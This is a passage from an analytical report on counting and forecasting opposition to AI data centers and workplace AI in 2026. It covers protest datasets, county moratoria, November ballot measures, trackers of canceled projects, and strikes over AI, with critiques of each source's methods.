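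Journalists picked these cases, so the cases can't show how large a typical crowd is. But they suggest that assuming a "small" crowd by default may overestimate turnout at a protest against a data center.

### From 15 a month to 142 in a day

ACLED counted close to 75 demonstrations against data centers in the United States from January to April 2026, with over 40 percent of them in April. That works out to about 30 demonstrations in April, roughly double the average of 15 a month over the previous three months.

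The rise looks much larger as a share of all protests. ACLED recorded 3,167 US demonstrations in March and 789 in April. If a third of the earlier 45 data center demonstrations took place in March, the share rose eightfold, from about 0.5 percent that month to 3.8 percent in April. Most of that increase comes from the fall in total demonstrations after March, when the third round of "No Kings" protests against Trump produced the largest day of mobilization in years on the 28th. ACLED correctly observed that data centers drew roughly as many demonstrations in April as opposition to Trump did, but this partly reflects how few demonstrations there were that month. The count is therefore a better guide than the share for forecasting opposition to AI.

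Humans First coordinated its national day of protest on July 18. Reuters reported 142 protests that Saturday, nearly five times ACLED's count for all of April and almost twice its count for January through April. Texas had 18, Georgia 11, California 8, and Pennsylvania, Florida and Indiana 7 each. The other 36 states had 84 in total, an average of between two and three per state.

ACLED's counts and the totals reported for coordinated days measure different things. ACLED's coders add an event when a report of it meets their rules, so they can miss a real protest that no outlet covered. A total for a coordinated day usually starts from the organizers' list, which can include a site where nobody came or two listings for one gathering. The total also depends on when someone reads the list. The New Republic put the day's targets at 120 construction projects in 37 states, figures from an earlier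 listing. A fair comparison would apply ACLED's rules to all 142 entries and count how many meet them.

The crowds were modest too. Humans First's spokesman had no national turnout figure for reporters that day, and local organizers told Reuters that attendance fell short of expectations in Atlanta and some rural areas. CoStar, a real estate data company, reported "thousands" of protesters in at least 142 locations. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,999, the average crowd was between 14 and 70 people.

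Not all the protesters wanted construction to stop. Humans First's co-founder, Amy Kremer, and some other organizers told Reuters that they don't support moratoriums. Their demands included transparency from developers, protection of water and other resources, and well-paid union jobs. Counting all 142 protests as support for a halt would therefore misrepresent what many participants wanted.

### Why bursts defeat a trend line

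A straight line fitted to the four monthly ACLED counts available in early May (15, 15, 15 and 30) rises by 4.5 a month and gives a forecast of 39 protests for July. Assuming instead that April's doubling would repeat every month gives 240. Neither forecast indicates that most of July's protests would fall on one day.

The line forecasts even less accurately afterwards. Suppose May and June had 30 demonstrations each, and July had 30 plus the 142 (all figures except the 142 are invented). A line through the seven months then predicts about 118 for August. Without that one Saturday, it predicts 36. One organization's decision alone has more than tripled the forecast.

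The underlying trouble is that trend models usually treat events as independent. In April there was about one data center demonstration a day. If protests arose independently at that rate, the number per day would follow a Poisson distribution:

P(k protests in a day) = e⁻¹ / k!

On that assumption, a day with ten or more protests should occur about once in nine million days, and a day with 142 is effectively impossible. People in 142 towns did not choose July 18 independently. For some purposes, such as estimating how often national organizers call a day of action, all the protests that Saturday should count as one event.

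Other causes show the same pattern. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *It's the Climate Change, Stupid!* reports that a handful of days produced most of the environmental protest activity in the consortium's data during Trump's first term, and that every peak was tied to a national or global campaign. But some bursts of protest are not scheduled in advance. In January 2026, the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minnesota during an immigration crackdown led to over 1,000 demonstrations across the country.

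Kremer promoted the July protests in an opinion piece four days beforehand. A forecast based on the list of 120 would have come within about 15 percent of the final number, far closer than either extrapolation. Nobody could have known the date of the Minnesota killings in advance. It therefore makes sense to forecast separately the ordinary level of local protest, the coordinated days that organizers have already announced, and the chance of an unplanned shock.

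Some evidence suggests that the ordinary level rose in 2026. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), from the Soufan Center, a security research group, tracked posts about data centers, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. It found that the peaks followed particular events, but also that a surge beginning in April 2026 had raised the baseline. One cluster of posts in late May grew out of a viral video about brown drinking water near a Meta construction site in Georgia. Posting takes far less effort than protesting, so these data can't stand in for a count of demonstrations. Still, the timing matches the doubling in ACLED's figures, which come from a different kind of source.

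### The August protests against Flock

A month after the data center protests, opponents of license-plate cameras held a larger national action. DeFlock, a group named after the camera company Flock, organized a week of events to coincide with the company's police convention in Atlanta. *'It seemed like every town in America had something going on'* (2026), from the local news outlet ACPC, reports that DeFlock counted 485 events across the country, 26 of them in Georgia. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) cites organizers as saying that more than 25,000 people had registered. That would be about 52 people per event if everyone came, but people who register for free events often don't attend.

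Many of the 485 events wouldn't enter a protest dataset. ACPC describes three of them. The one in Marietta was a four-hour program at which audience members spoke, the one in Madison County, "Popsicles for Privacy", was a slide presentation to about 30 neighbors, and the third was a protest outside the convention. The Crowd Counting Consortium excludes meetings, so probably only the third would qualify. Some of its roughly 80 participants had also been in Marietta the night before, so adding up attendance would count them twice.

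Protests did surge, however. ACLED, which applies the same rules every month, reported more than double the number of anti-Flock protests it had ever recorded before. That comparison is much better evidence of a change than DeFlock's total, because DeFlock has no earlier week of action for comparison.

The cause of the surge is harder to establish. Organizers credited heavy news coverage of Flock, which included stories of police officers using the cameras to stalk former partners. Such coverage can raise the count by bringing people out to protest and by sending reporters to events they would otherwise have skipped. ACLED could partly separate these effects by checking whether the increase also appears in towns where the same local newspaper covered council meetings and protests throughout the period.

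By autumn, ACLED considered opposition to data centers, along with immigration and No Kings, a protest issue that could shape key congressional races in the midterms.

### Marches on AI companies

Groups that object to advanced AI itself have held far fewer demonstrations. PauseAI started in May 2023 with a small protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later it held protests in 13 countries before an AI summit in Seoul. In June 2025, about 60 people at its London protest accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises about risk assessment when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group, wants a permanent ban on building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). It called a demonstration for July 2025 under the slogan "Close OpenAI!"

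Sixty people is a larger crowd than reporters found at the data center protests in Atlanta, Tyler or Imperial County. The two movements differ in the number of places where they can act. Each planned data center creates a local target and worried neighbors, whereas the leading AI companies have offices in only a few cities. Marches on AI companies are so rare that one extra protest can double the monthly rate, so that rate means very little. A forecaster would do better to follow the groups' announcements and the dates of summits and model releases.

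Some demonstrations oppose both AI and data centers. A photograph in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, 2026) shows protesters carrying a "Pull the plug" banner through King's Cross toward Meta's London offices, in a demonstration against data centers and unregulated AI. A coder who records only one claim per protest would have to omit one of these causes.

Other protesters target an AI company because of its customers. In July 2025 members of Jewish Voice for Peace demonstrated at offices of Palantir, a data analysis company, in Seattle, Denver, New York and Palo Alto to oppose its work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. If the protesters wanted to stop the use of Palantir's software, these protests count as organized opposition to an AI deployment, though a search for the word "AI" could easily miss them.

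### Protests outside the United States

Most of the published counts are American, and the evidence from other countries consists largely of individual cases. Voice actors demonstrated in Mexico City in July 2025 after the national electoral institute used a dead actor's voice without permission. They wanted the city's legislature to require consent, credit and royalties for the use of a voice. In June 2025, animation workers protested against generative AI at their industry's main festival, in Annecy, France, with support from more than 20 unions and other organizations in Europe. Rogers describes local campaigns against data centers in several countries and counts one in a Dutch town among the clearest victories.

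ACLED's worldwide data could in principle be used to turn such cases into rates, but raw totals by country would mislead. India had 18,074 demonstrations of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026, more than any other country and 17.5 percent of the world total, according to Business Standard's *India leads world in demonstrations for fifth straight year* (2026). But India also has between 17 and 18 percent of the world's people, so its rate per person is about the world average. Official Indian data might have provided a check on ACLED's figure, but the newspaper notes that no official data on agitations have been available since 2016.

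### What biases the counts

Uneven news coverage is the most obvious source of error. A protest in a town with a daily newspaper is more likely to reach a dataset than one in a county with no local reporters, and many data centers are built in rural counties. The CCC warns users that "absence of events isn't evidence of absence." It also records an event's city or town but no street address, so when a town has several projects nearby, researchers have to guess which one a protest was about.

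Well-organized opposition can also be missing from counts of demonstrations. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S* (Shah, 2026) reports that Laura Beth, a resident of Coweta County, Georgia, started a Facebook group after learning of a planned data center behind her home. More than 8,000 people have joined, and members have gathered signatures, put up yard signs and begun a legal fight. Because none of these activities is a demonstration, the county could look the same in a protest dataset as one where nobody objected.

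Keyword searches return irrelevant events and miss relevant ones. The CCC's dashboard matches the start of words unless the user adds quotation marks, so a search for AI also returns claims about aid, aircraft and airports. With quotation marks, the search avoids these but misses a sign that mentions only ChatGPT. A search for "data center" misses "hyperscale", "server farm" and the code names that developers give their projects, as in the name of the Coweta County group "Stop Project Sail". A careful researcher would publish the search terms, read samples of the included and excluded records, and report both error rates.

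Duplicates inflate the count when several outlets run the same story. Rogers's article appeared in Waging Nonviolence on July 23 as *The data center fight is going global* and a week later in Truthout under its other title. The Daily Signal carried the Reuters story about the July protests. Software may treat these obvious reprints as separate reports, particularly if it uses the publication date as the protest date. This error is especially likely with national days of action, because every local story about one town also mentions the other 141.

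*Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016), the best-known test of machine coding, compared GDELT and a second automated system, ICEWS, with collections that people had coded. The two automated systems seldom agreed about protests, and only about a fifth of the GDELT protest records that the researchers could check referred to a real protest. GDELT could still show a trend if the share of false records stayed the same every month, but that's unlikely for AI because news coverage of it has grown so quickly. Current language models could remove most of the false records, but they can't recover protests that nobody wrote about.

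For the datasets that people code, which Dorff, Adcox and Konet review in *Data Innovations on Protests in the United States* (2023), false records are a smaller worry than missing ones. Two such datasets can give a rough estimate of what both have missed, by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose ACLED has 30 data center protests in a month, the CCC has 40, and 20 appear in both. The CCC has therefore caught 20 of ACLED's 30, or two thirds. If it catches two thirds of all protests, the true number is

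(30 × 40) / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different protests, so the estimate of 60 implies that both missed about 10. The method assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make a protest more likely to appear in the other. That is false here, because both projects find protests through news reports and both will notice a large one. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too low and is best read as a minimum.

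## Local meetings, moratoria and ballots on data centers

The Crowd Counting Consortium's data exclude residents who object to a data center at a council meeting, but many councils film their meetings. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, used these recordings to measure that opposition. They extended LocalView, a public database of local government meetings, to nearly 150,000 transcripts from 48 states between 2007 and 2026. A search for "data center", "data centre" and "server farm" found 1,707 meetings.

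The share of local meetings that mentioned data centers rose from less than 1 percent in the first three months of 2023 to nearly 10 percent in March and April 2026. Mentions of casinos, drug treatment clinics and sports arenas, which neighbors also tend to oppose, stayed roughly flat, so longer meetings or better transcripts can't explain the rise. Not every mention is an objection, though, and some of the early ones may refer to a town's own computer room.

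To find out who objected, the researchers divided the relevant parts of the transcripts into about 10,000 blocks of ten sentences. They coded 128 blocks by hand for topic, speaker and tone, then gave them as examples to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which coded the full set. For each meeting, they subtracted the share of negative discussion from the share of positive discussion, leaving out neutral blocks. The balance was nearly 25 points positive where only officials discussed data centers, and about 60 points negative where members of the public supplied more than three quarters of the discussion. Speakers were most favorable when they talked about jobs and most hostile on air quality and noise.

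The model agreed with the human coders on 75 to 97 percent of blocks, depending on the topic. Agreement was 81 percent on whether the speaker was a member of the public, 74 percent on whether the speaker was an official, and 76 percent on tone. Most disagreements over tone involved neutral blocks. The model reversed the tone of only four of the 67 blocks the humans coded as clearly positive or negative.

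Agreement could well be lower on new material, because the researchers tested the model on the same 128 blocks they had used as examples. High agreement is also easy to reach on a rare topic. If noise comes up in 10 of 100 blocks, a model that never detects it still agrees with the humans 90 percent of the time.

These errors probably don't explain the gap between residents and officials. Confusing the two at random would make the gap look smaller, since each group's average would include some of the other's remarks. The model could have widened the gap if it used tone to identify speakers, for example by labeling an angry official as a resident, but that alone is unlikely to produce a difference of 85 points.

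Homeowners with free time are more likely to attend hearings, so the people who speak there aren't representative of the town. Rauh and colleagues also didn't track the decisions that followed the meetings, so their data don't show how often a hostile hearing leads to a refusal.

### Which counties act, and when

Miklian starts from decisions to restrict data centers, which the study takes from Moratorium Nation, and merges four public sources into an inventory of 2,191 data center projects. After removing records that lack a usable date, don't specifically cover data centers or are still pending, the study has 603 restrictions in 445 counties from January 2017 to October 2026. Of these, 534 date from 2026. The true share from 2026 may be a little lower, because the people who compiled the records searched systematically only from May to July 2026 and could easily have missed a short pause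 that expired years ago. They also flagged 234 of the 603 records for further checking.

Of the 445 counties that adopted restrictions, 256 had no project on record. But restrictions were more common in counties with a project, 27 percent of which adopted them (189 of 703), compared with 10 percent of counties without one (256 of 2,519). Counties without a project account for most of the restrictions because there are so many of them.

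Some of these places were reacting to a project nearby. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), from Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centers for six months after developers approached towns around it. Other places seem to have acted as a precaution. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because its water supply is limited, although nobody had proposed a specific project. Miklian's inventory can miss projects that developers are still negotiating in private, so the number of counties that acted with no project in view is probably below 256.

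To measure the effect of an announcement, Miklian compares 274 counties whose first project has a known announcement month with 2,507 counties that have no recorded project. More than 400 other counties with projects are in neither group, probably because the announcement month is unknown. Each county contributes one observation per month until its first restriction, as in any hazard calculation. A regression then compares counties within the same calendar month, so that the general rise in restrictions during 2026 is not mistaken for an effect of that year's announcements.

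In the announcement month and the five months after it, a county's monthly chance of a first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher than in counties that had not yet had an announcement (standard error 0.39, 95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.0 to 2.5). Over those six months, the increase adds up to about ten percentage points (1 − 0.9824⁶). The monthly difference fell to 0.38 points in the next six months and was 0.49 points from the twelfth month on.

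This is the study's firmest result, but the decline after six months has two possible explanations. Councils may find it harder to act once permits and contracts are in place, or the counties most willing to act may do so early and drop out of the sample, leaving mostly reluctant ones. If the second explanation is right, residents who organize in month eight of a dispute haven't necessarily missed their chance.

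Miklian also followed 164 counties that had no restriction by the end of the announcement month and had five more months of data. Twenty-one of them, or about 13 percent, adopted one during those five months. That rate is a reasonable starting point for forecasting whether a county will restrict data centers within six months of learning about a project. For an announcement in late 2026, the figure should probably be higher, because this group includes counties where developers announced projects in 2025, when restrictions were much rarer.

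Averaging over the whole period since 2017 would give far too low a rate, because it contains only 325 first restrictions in 326,374 county-months, or about 0.1 percent a month. If nine tenths of the 256 counties that adopted restrictions without a project did so in the first ten months of 2026, in line with restrictions overall, the monthly rate for counties without a project was about 0.9 percent in that period, nine times as high. At that rate, a county where nobody has proposed a data center has about a 5 percent chance of adopting a restriction within six months.

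Miklian concludes that residents are also more likely to succeed where local news is strong. Reporters do seem to inform residents. By the month a project first appeared in the records, they had covered it in 60 percent of counties with at least three news outlets and 40 percent of counties with fewer. In 15 counties they published the date of an upcoming hearing or vote, typically 12 days ahead, and residents took part in 11 of those counties. But among the 164 counties, those with coverage adopted restrictions at almost the same rate as those without (11 of 82 and 10 of 82). Records show citizens' actions in more of the counties with coverage (22 of 95) than without (9 of 96), but researchers learn of such actions largely from the news, so better records could explain part of that difference.

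### Do restrictions spread?

An opposition group that works in two counties can take the text of a moratorium adopted in one to officials in the other. Miklian tests whether this happens by looking at each county during the three months after a connected county adopted its first restriction. The table gives the raw results and the differences that remain after comparing counties in the same state and month and adjusting for each county's own projects and its neighbors' earlier restrictions.

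| Connection to a county that recently acted | Months ending in a first restriction | Adjusted monthly difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor with a shared opposition group | 5 of 54 | 5.76 points | −1.22 to 12.73 |
| Shared group, no common border | 14 of 202 | 1.41 points | −0.15 to 2.97 |
| Shared news website, no common border | 9 of 280 | 0.88 points | −0.90 to 2.67 |

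The raw rates of 9, 7 and 3 percent are far above the overall average of about one first restriction in 900 county-months, but that average goes back to 2017, while most of the months in the table probably fall in 2026, when restrictions were common everywhere. After the adjustments, all three intervals include zero. Miklian's abstract refers to a "strong proximity spillover effect", but the body of the paper more accurately calls the result for neighboring counties inconclusive.

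The data on shared groups are also poor. Miklian had language models compare 100 records from the opposition tracker with excerpts from their sources. The models classified the named group as fully supported in only seven cases and partially supported in ten. Organizers may also choose to work where officials already agree with them. Two connected counties would then tend to act around the same time even if neither influenced the other.

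Two cases in Iowa show how hard it is to tell whether one local pause prompted another. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data center applications, and seven weeks later the city of Waterloo, in Black Hawk County, adopted its own pause. Waterloo's residents may have taken the idea from Linn County. But they had also just learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar, which could have been reason enough to want a pause.

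Restrictions may still spread. The estimates are all positive, and those for shared groups rest on only five and fourteen adoptions, too few to rule out an effect. If the estimate of 1.41 points for distant counties held up with more data, a shared group would be almost as useful for forecasting as a new project announcement. For now, a restriction in a connected county justifies at most a small upward adjustment to the forecast.

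### Construction after an early restriction

A moratorium matters less to opponents if the data center is built anyway. Miklian has both the county and the month of announcement for 898 projects. By October 2026, developers had started construction on 388 and canceled 95, and the remaining 415 were still at the announcement stage. An early restriction here means one anywhere in the project's county within the study's six-month window.

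Construction had started on 18 of the 110 projects that faced an early restriction, or 16 percent, and on 370 of the other 788, or 47 percent. Most of this 31-point gap comes from the projects' ages. Developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so these had at most ten months to break ground. In a regression that compares projects announced in the same month and adjusts for their reported size, the gap shrinks to 7.89 points. The 95 percent interval runs from 16.75 points lower for restricted projects to 1.99 points higher, so the data are compatible with a substantial effect or with none.

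Miklian writes that restrictions adopted within six months are more likely to halt construction than those attempted later. The study's comparison doesn't test this, because it compares early restrictions with all other cases, including counties that never adopted one. The estimate's uncertainty interval includes zero for the six-month window and for the alternative windows of three, nine and twelve months.

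The dates leave even more doubt about whether restrictions caused cancellations. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects. The restriction came first in eight cases, the cancellation in ten, and both fell in the same month in six. A restriction can't have caused a cancellation that came before it, although residents' pressure might have led to both.

A restriction somewhere in a project's county may not apply to that project. A city's ordinance covers only land inside the city, and many moratoria exempt projects already under review. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but exempted a data center that the company Nebius had already proposed. The study still counts the Nebius project as facing a restriction. Without that project, the estimated gap is 8.76 points, and the interval still includes zero.

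### More construction where residents had organized

Early restrictions were associated with a larger reduction in construction in counties with no earlier opposition on record. Miklian had expected the larger reduction where residents had already organized. Of the 110 projects, 71 were in counties with an opposition action on record before the first restriction, and 17 of those had started construction. Only one of the other 39 had. After adjustment, projects in counties with earlier recorded action were 1.35 percentage points less likely to have started than projects that faced no early restriction, while those in counties without it were 20.16 points less likely. The difference is 18.81 points, with an interval of 6.67 to 31.12, which excludes zero.

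Miklian suggests that when a council restricts data centers before residents demand it, developers have an early warning to look elsewhere. Councils that act under pressure are more often responding to a particular project, and the restriction may come too late to stop that project. In March 2026, for example, Birmingham, Alabama, adopted a 180-day pause on new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The pause gave residents time to influence the rules for future sites, but two projects already in the permit process could continue.

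Organized opposition could also be a sign that a project is well advanced. Residents often have little to fight until a developer files a permit application, and by then the project is closer to construction than one that has only been announced. A forecaster could then infer something about the project's stage from the protest, even though the protest had not made construction more likely. Miklian also considers this explanation.

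Gaps in the records could produce the same pattern. When a developer drops a plan after two months, residents have had little time to organize, and reporters may have had little to write about. The four sources on opposition, which include ACLED and the Crowd Counting Consortium, would also miss many residents who objected only at a hearing. Some of the 39 projects may therefore have faced opposition that nobody recorded.

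The numbers are also small. If four more of the 39 had broken ground, the shares would be 13 percent and 24 percent, a difference that would hardly be surprising. Developers had canceled a similar share of each group, 10 of the 39 and 14 of the 71. By October 2026, 28 of the 39 had neither started nor been canceled, so the gap could narrow as they move ahead.

Recording each project's permit stage on the date of the first protest would help distinguish between these explanations. If the gap disappeared among projects at the same stage, Miklian's early-warning theory would lose much of its support. Until then, residents have no good reason to conclude from this result that organizing backfires. Forecasters can still use the correlation cautiously, because it doesn't have to be causal to help predict which projects will be built.

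### The ballots of November 3, 2026

Miklian identified 42 ballot questions on data centers that voters decided on November 3, 2026, in 39 jurisdictions across eight states. Voters approved all 29 questions that proposed restrictions (26 binding, three advisory) and rejected all 13 that proposed permitting or supporting development (six binding, seven advisory). The paper's abstract mistakenly describes all 42 as data center proposals that voters rejected. The restrictive side's share of the vote ranged from 60.1 to 88.3 percent, with a median of 77.2 percent.

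The results didn't follow party lines. Of the 41 questions that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential vote, 32 were in places that had favored Donald Trump. The restrictive side won 79.7 percent of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82.4 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 64.7 percent.

Press reports differ slightly on the number of measures. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states and a Bloomberg report of one town that voted in favor of data centers. Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) also gives a total of 41, while Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports 45.

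The most likely explanation is that the lists contain different measures. CNBC's list covers two more states than Miklian's, so it must include at least two questions that Miklian's doesn't, and the exception may be one of them. Miklian also counted only questions specifically about data centers, which could exclude a broader vote on zoning or taxes. The studies may also use different units. Wilmington, Ohio, for example, voted on four separate rezonings, which could be counted as four questions or as one town. All 42 results in Miklian's list and the one exception in the press could therefore be correct.

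For a forecast, the discrepancy hardly matters. A simple way to avoid treating an unbroken record as certainty is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

P(restrictive side wins) = (wins + 1) / (votes + 2)

The rule gives 43/44 (97.7 percent) with Miklian's tally and 41/43 (95.3 percent) with the press tally. Both estimates are probably too high, because the rule treats the votes as independent. All of them took place on the same day, in the same national mood, and four were in one town.

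The ballot results are also weak evidence about places that didn't vote. A question usually reaches the ballot because opponents collected signatures or officials saw a dispute coming, so a town that welcomes its data center is less likely to hold a vote. Still, most voters in the places that voted sided with the hostile speakers at local meetings, which suggests that those speakers aren't always a vocal minority.

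The number of ballot questions was harder to predict than their results. In late September, Data Center Watch counted 17 data center measures that had advanced in the 2026 election cycle and another ten that had been proposed but had not advanced. The press and Miklian later found more than twice as many on a single day. Some measures may have qualified late, but more likely the September list missed many small-town questions. A forecaster who treated that list as complete would have predicted far too few.

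A vote against a project doesn't always stop it. Fortune (2026) reported in May that residents of Saline, Michigan, had voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later. Ten of Miklian's 42 ballot questions were advisory, so officials can ignore the results. A forecast about construction should give less weight to an advisory vote than to a binding ban.

Elections of candidates are harder to interpret because people vote for candidates for many reasons. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas's newly elected Democratic senator, James Talarico, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and that its new Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium. Before the election, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that positions on data centers consistently decide who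 wins.

### Counts of blocked and canceled projects

Several companies track how many projects opposition has stopped, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch uses the broadest definition, counting projects that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition and adding up their announced value. Its first summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. Later headline figures combine the two, including those for the first quarter of 2026 in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and for the second quarter in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

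Heatmap Pro, the data service of the energy news site Heatmap, has a narrower count of projects canceled after local pushback. Its staff compile it from press reports, public records and project announcements. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives the yearly figures, and Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) adds the first quarter of 2026. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, has a count for the third quarter that includes only projects stopped because of community opposition. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports the number of projects, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports their value.

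| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2023 to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
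| Heatmap | 2023 | Canceled | 2 | – |
| Heatmap | 2024 | Canceled | 6 | – |
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | – |
| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | Canceled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2025 | Stopped | 7 | – |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

For the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch lists nearly four times as many projects as Heatmap and three times the value ($130 billion against $41.7 billion). Delays probably explain most of the difference. Blocked projects made up 28 percent of the value in Data Center Watch's first summary. If that share still held in early 2026, about $37 billion of its total was blocked, which is close to Heatmap's figure.

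Delays are also harder to interpret, because a $5 billion campus adds the same amount to the total whether the company postpones it by two months or abandons it. Adding up the quarters overstates the total if the same campus runs into trouble in two quarters and is counted in both. The values are for announced plans, some of which the developer might never have carried out even without opposition.

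A single large project can make up much of a quarter's total value. The largest cancellation Heatmap recorded in early 2026 was Project Jarvis, a planned one-gigawatt data center near Port St. Lucie, Florida, worth up to $13.5 billion, or nearly a third of Heatmap's total for the quarter. It is also hard to tell why the project was canceled. It lost a planning board vote in October 2025, but its developers withdrew the application only in February, after Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed AI regulation. The number of projects is a steadier measure than their value, although it gives a small server building the same weight as Project Jarvis.

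Data Center Watch's totals fell by 40 percent in number and 48 percent in value between the first and second quarters of 2026. Its series has always been uneven, so the drop may not mean that opposition had peaked. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* attributed $98 billion to that quarter, 63 percent of the total for all of 2025. The trend in the number of opposition groups is clearer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, and TechSpot's article on the second quarter gives 843. The number doubled in three months and then almost stopped growing. New groups may be forming less often, or Data Center Watch may have found most of those that are easy to find online.

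Relae's figures suggest that projects continued to fail at a high rate in the third quarter. Sixteen stopped, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of them and ruled out four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae's 16 can't be read as a decline from Heatmap's 20 in the first quarter, because the two companies may disagree about which cancellations opposition caused. (Johnson gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million. That must be a slip, probably for billion, since the third quarter alone comes to $64 billion.)

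None of these counts is a base rate, because each covers only projects that ran into opposition. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* comes closer, reporting at least 25 cancellations in 2025 and nearly 100 projects that faced some opposition that year. If the cancellations came from that group, about one contested project in four was canceled. TechSpot reports that the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 made up more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch had begun tracking in that period. But Data Center Watch tracks opposition, so it is more likely to pick up a project once people object to it, and the share among all new projects is probably lower.

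Miklian's inventory doesn't depend on opposition in this way. Developers had canceled 95 of its 898 dated projects, or 11 percent, whatever the reason. That figure will change, since 415 of the projects were still waiting to start. Some of the canceled projects may also reappear in another county.

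## Strike records and disputes over AI at work

American workers with a union contract usually can't strike over AI until the contract expires, whereas residents can object to a data center as soon as they hear of it. The timing of strikes may therefore have little to do with when an employer introduces AI. Researchers who use strikes to measure opposition to AI need to know when workers were free to strike, as well as how many did.

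### Two counts of the same year

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) lists 30 major stoppages involving 306,800 workers. The Labor Action Tracker, a database run by researchers at Cornell University and the University of Illinois, doesn't have the bureau's 1,000-worker minimum. It lists 303 stoppages for the same year (298 strikes and five lockouts), according to the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025*. The bureau's minimum excludes, for example, a four-day strike by 580 hockey players.

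The tracker counts ten times as many strikes as the bureau because it includes small ones, but these add few workers. Tempest magazine puts the tracker's 2025 total at about 290,000 workers, slightly below the bureau's, possibly because the bureau also counts people at the same workplace whom the dispute kept from working.

The two sources can also show opposite trends. The Economic Policy Institute's title refers to a growing number of strikers, while Becker's Hospital Review's *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* reports that the stoppages recorded by the tracker fell by nearly 16 percent. Stoppages in health care and social assistance rose by 58.3 percent. The number of strikers can grow while the number of strikes falls if a few strikes are very large.

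Nobody appears to have published a count of stoppages in which workers made demands about AI or automation. Unlike the bureau's listing, the tracker includes workers' demands, the most common of which in 2023 were better pay, health and safety, and staffing, according to Fortune (2024). A researcher could search the tracker's records for AI, but for now the evidence consists of individual disputes.

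The importance of those disputes depends on whether we count stoppages, strikers or days lost. In 2023, hotels and restaurants had a third of all US stoppages, while the information industry, which includes Hollywood, had 34.5 percent of the strikers and 83.8 percent of the days lost. Two strikes in which AI was an issue therefore added little to the number of stoppages but accounted for most of the days lost.

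### Hollywood, video games and the docks

Four American disputes between 2023 and 2025 produced the best-known settlements on AI or automation.

| Dispute | Length | Workers | Main terms on AI or automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and TV writers, 2023 | 148 days | about 11,500 | Studios can't use AI to write scripts or make writers use it |
| Film and TV actors, 2023 | 118 days | about 160,000 | Consent and pay for digital replicas |
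| Video game performers, 2024–2025 | 320 days | about 2,500 | Consent, disclosure and minimum pay for replicas |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2024–2025 | 3 days | about 45,000 | Limits on automation and job guarantees |

AI was one of several issues for the writers. Before the strike, the Writers Guild of America wanted minimum pay to rise by 6 percent and then by 5 percent in each of the next two years, while the studios offered 4, 3 and 2 percent, according to the guild's *What We Won*. The settlement allows a writer to use AI if the studio agrees. It left a large gap by not prohibiting studios from training AI on writers' work, as Good Morning America reported. Even so, 99 percent of those who voted approved it, according to Michigan Public (2023).

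The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. If a studio uses a replica in place of a background actor, it must pay that actor for each day of work replaced. To use the replica in another film, the studio must get the actor's consent again and negotiate separately. Critics said the rules did too little to stop AI from replacing actors, according to the labor law blog OnLabor.

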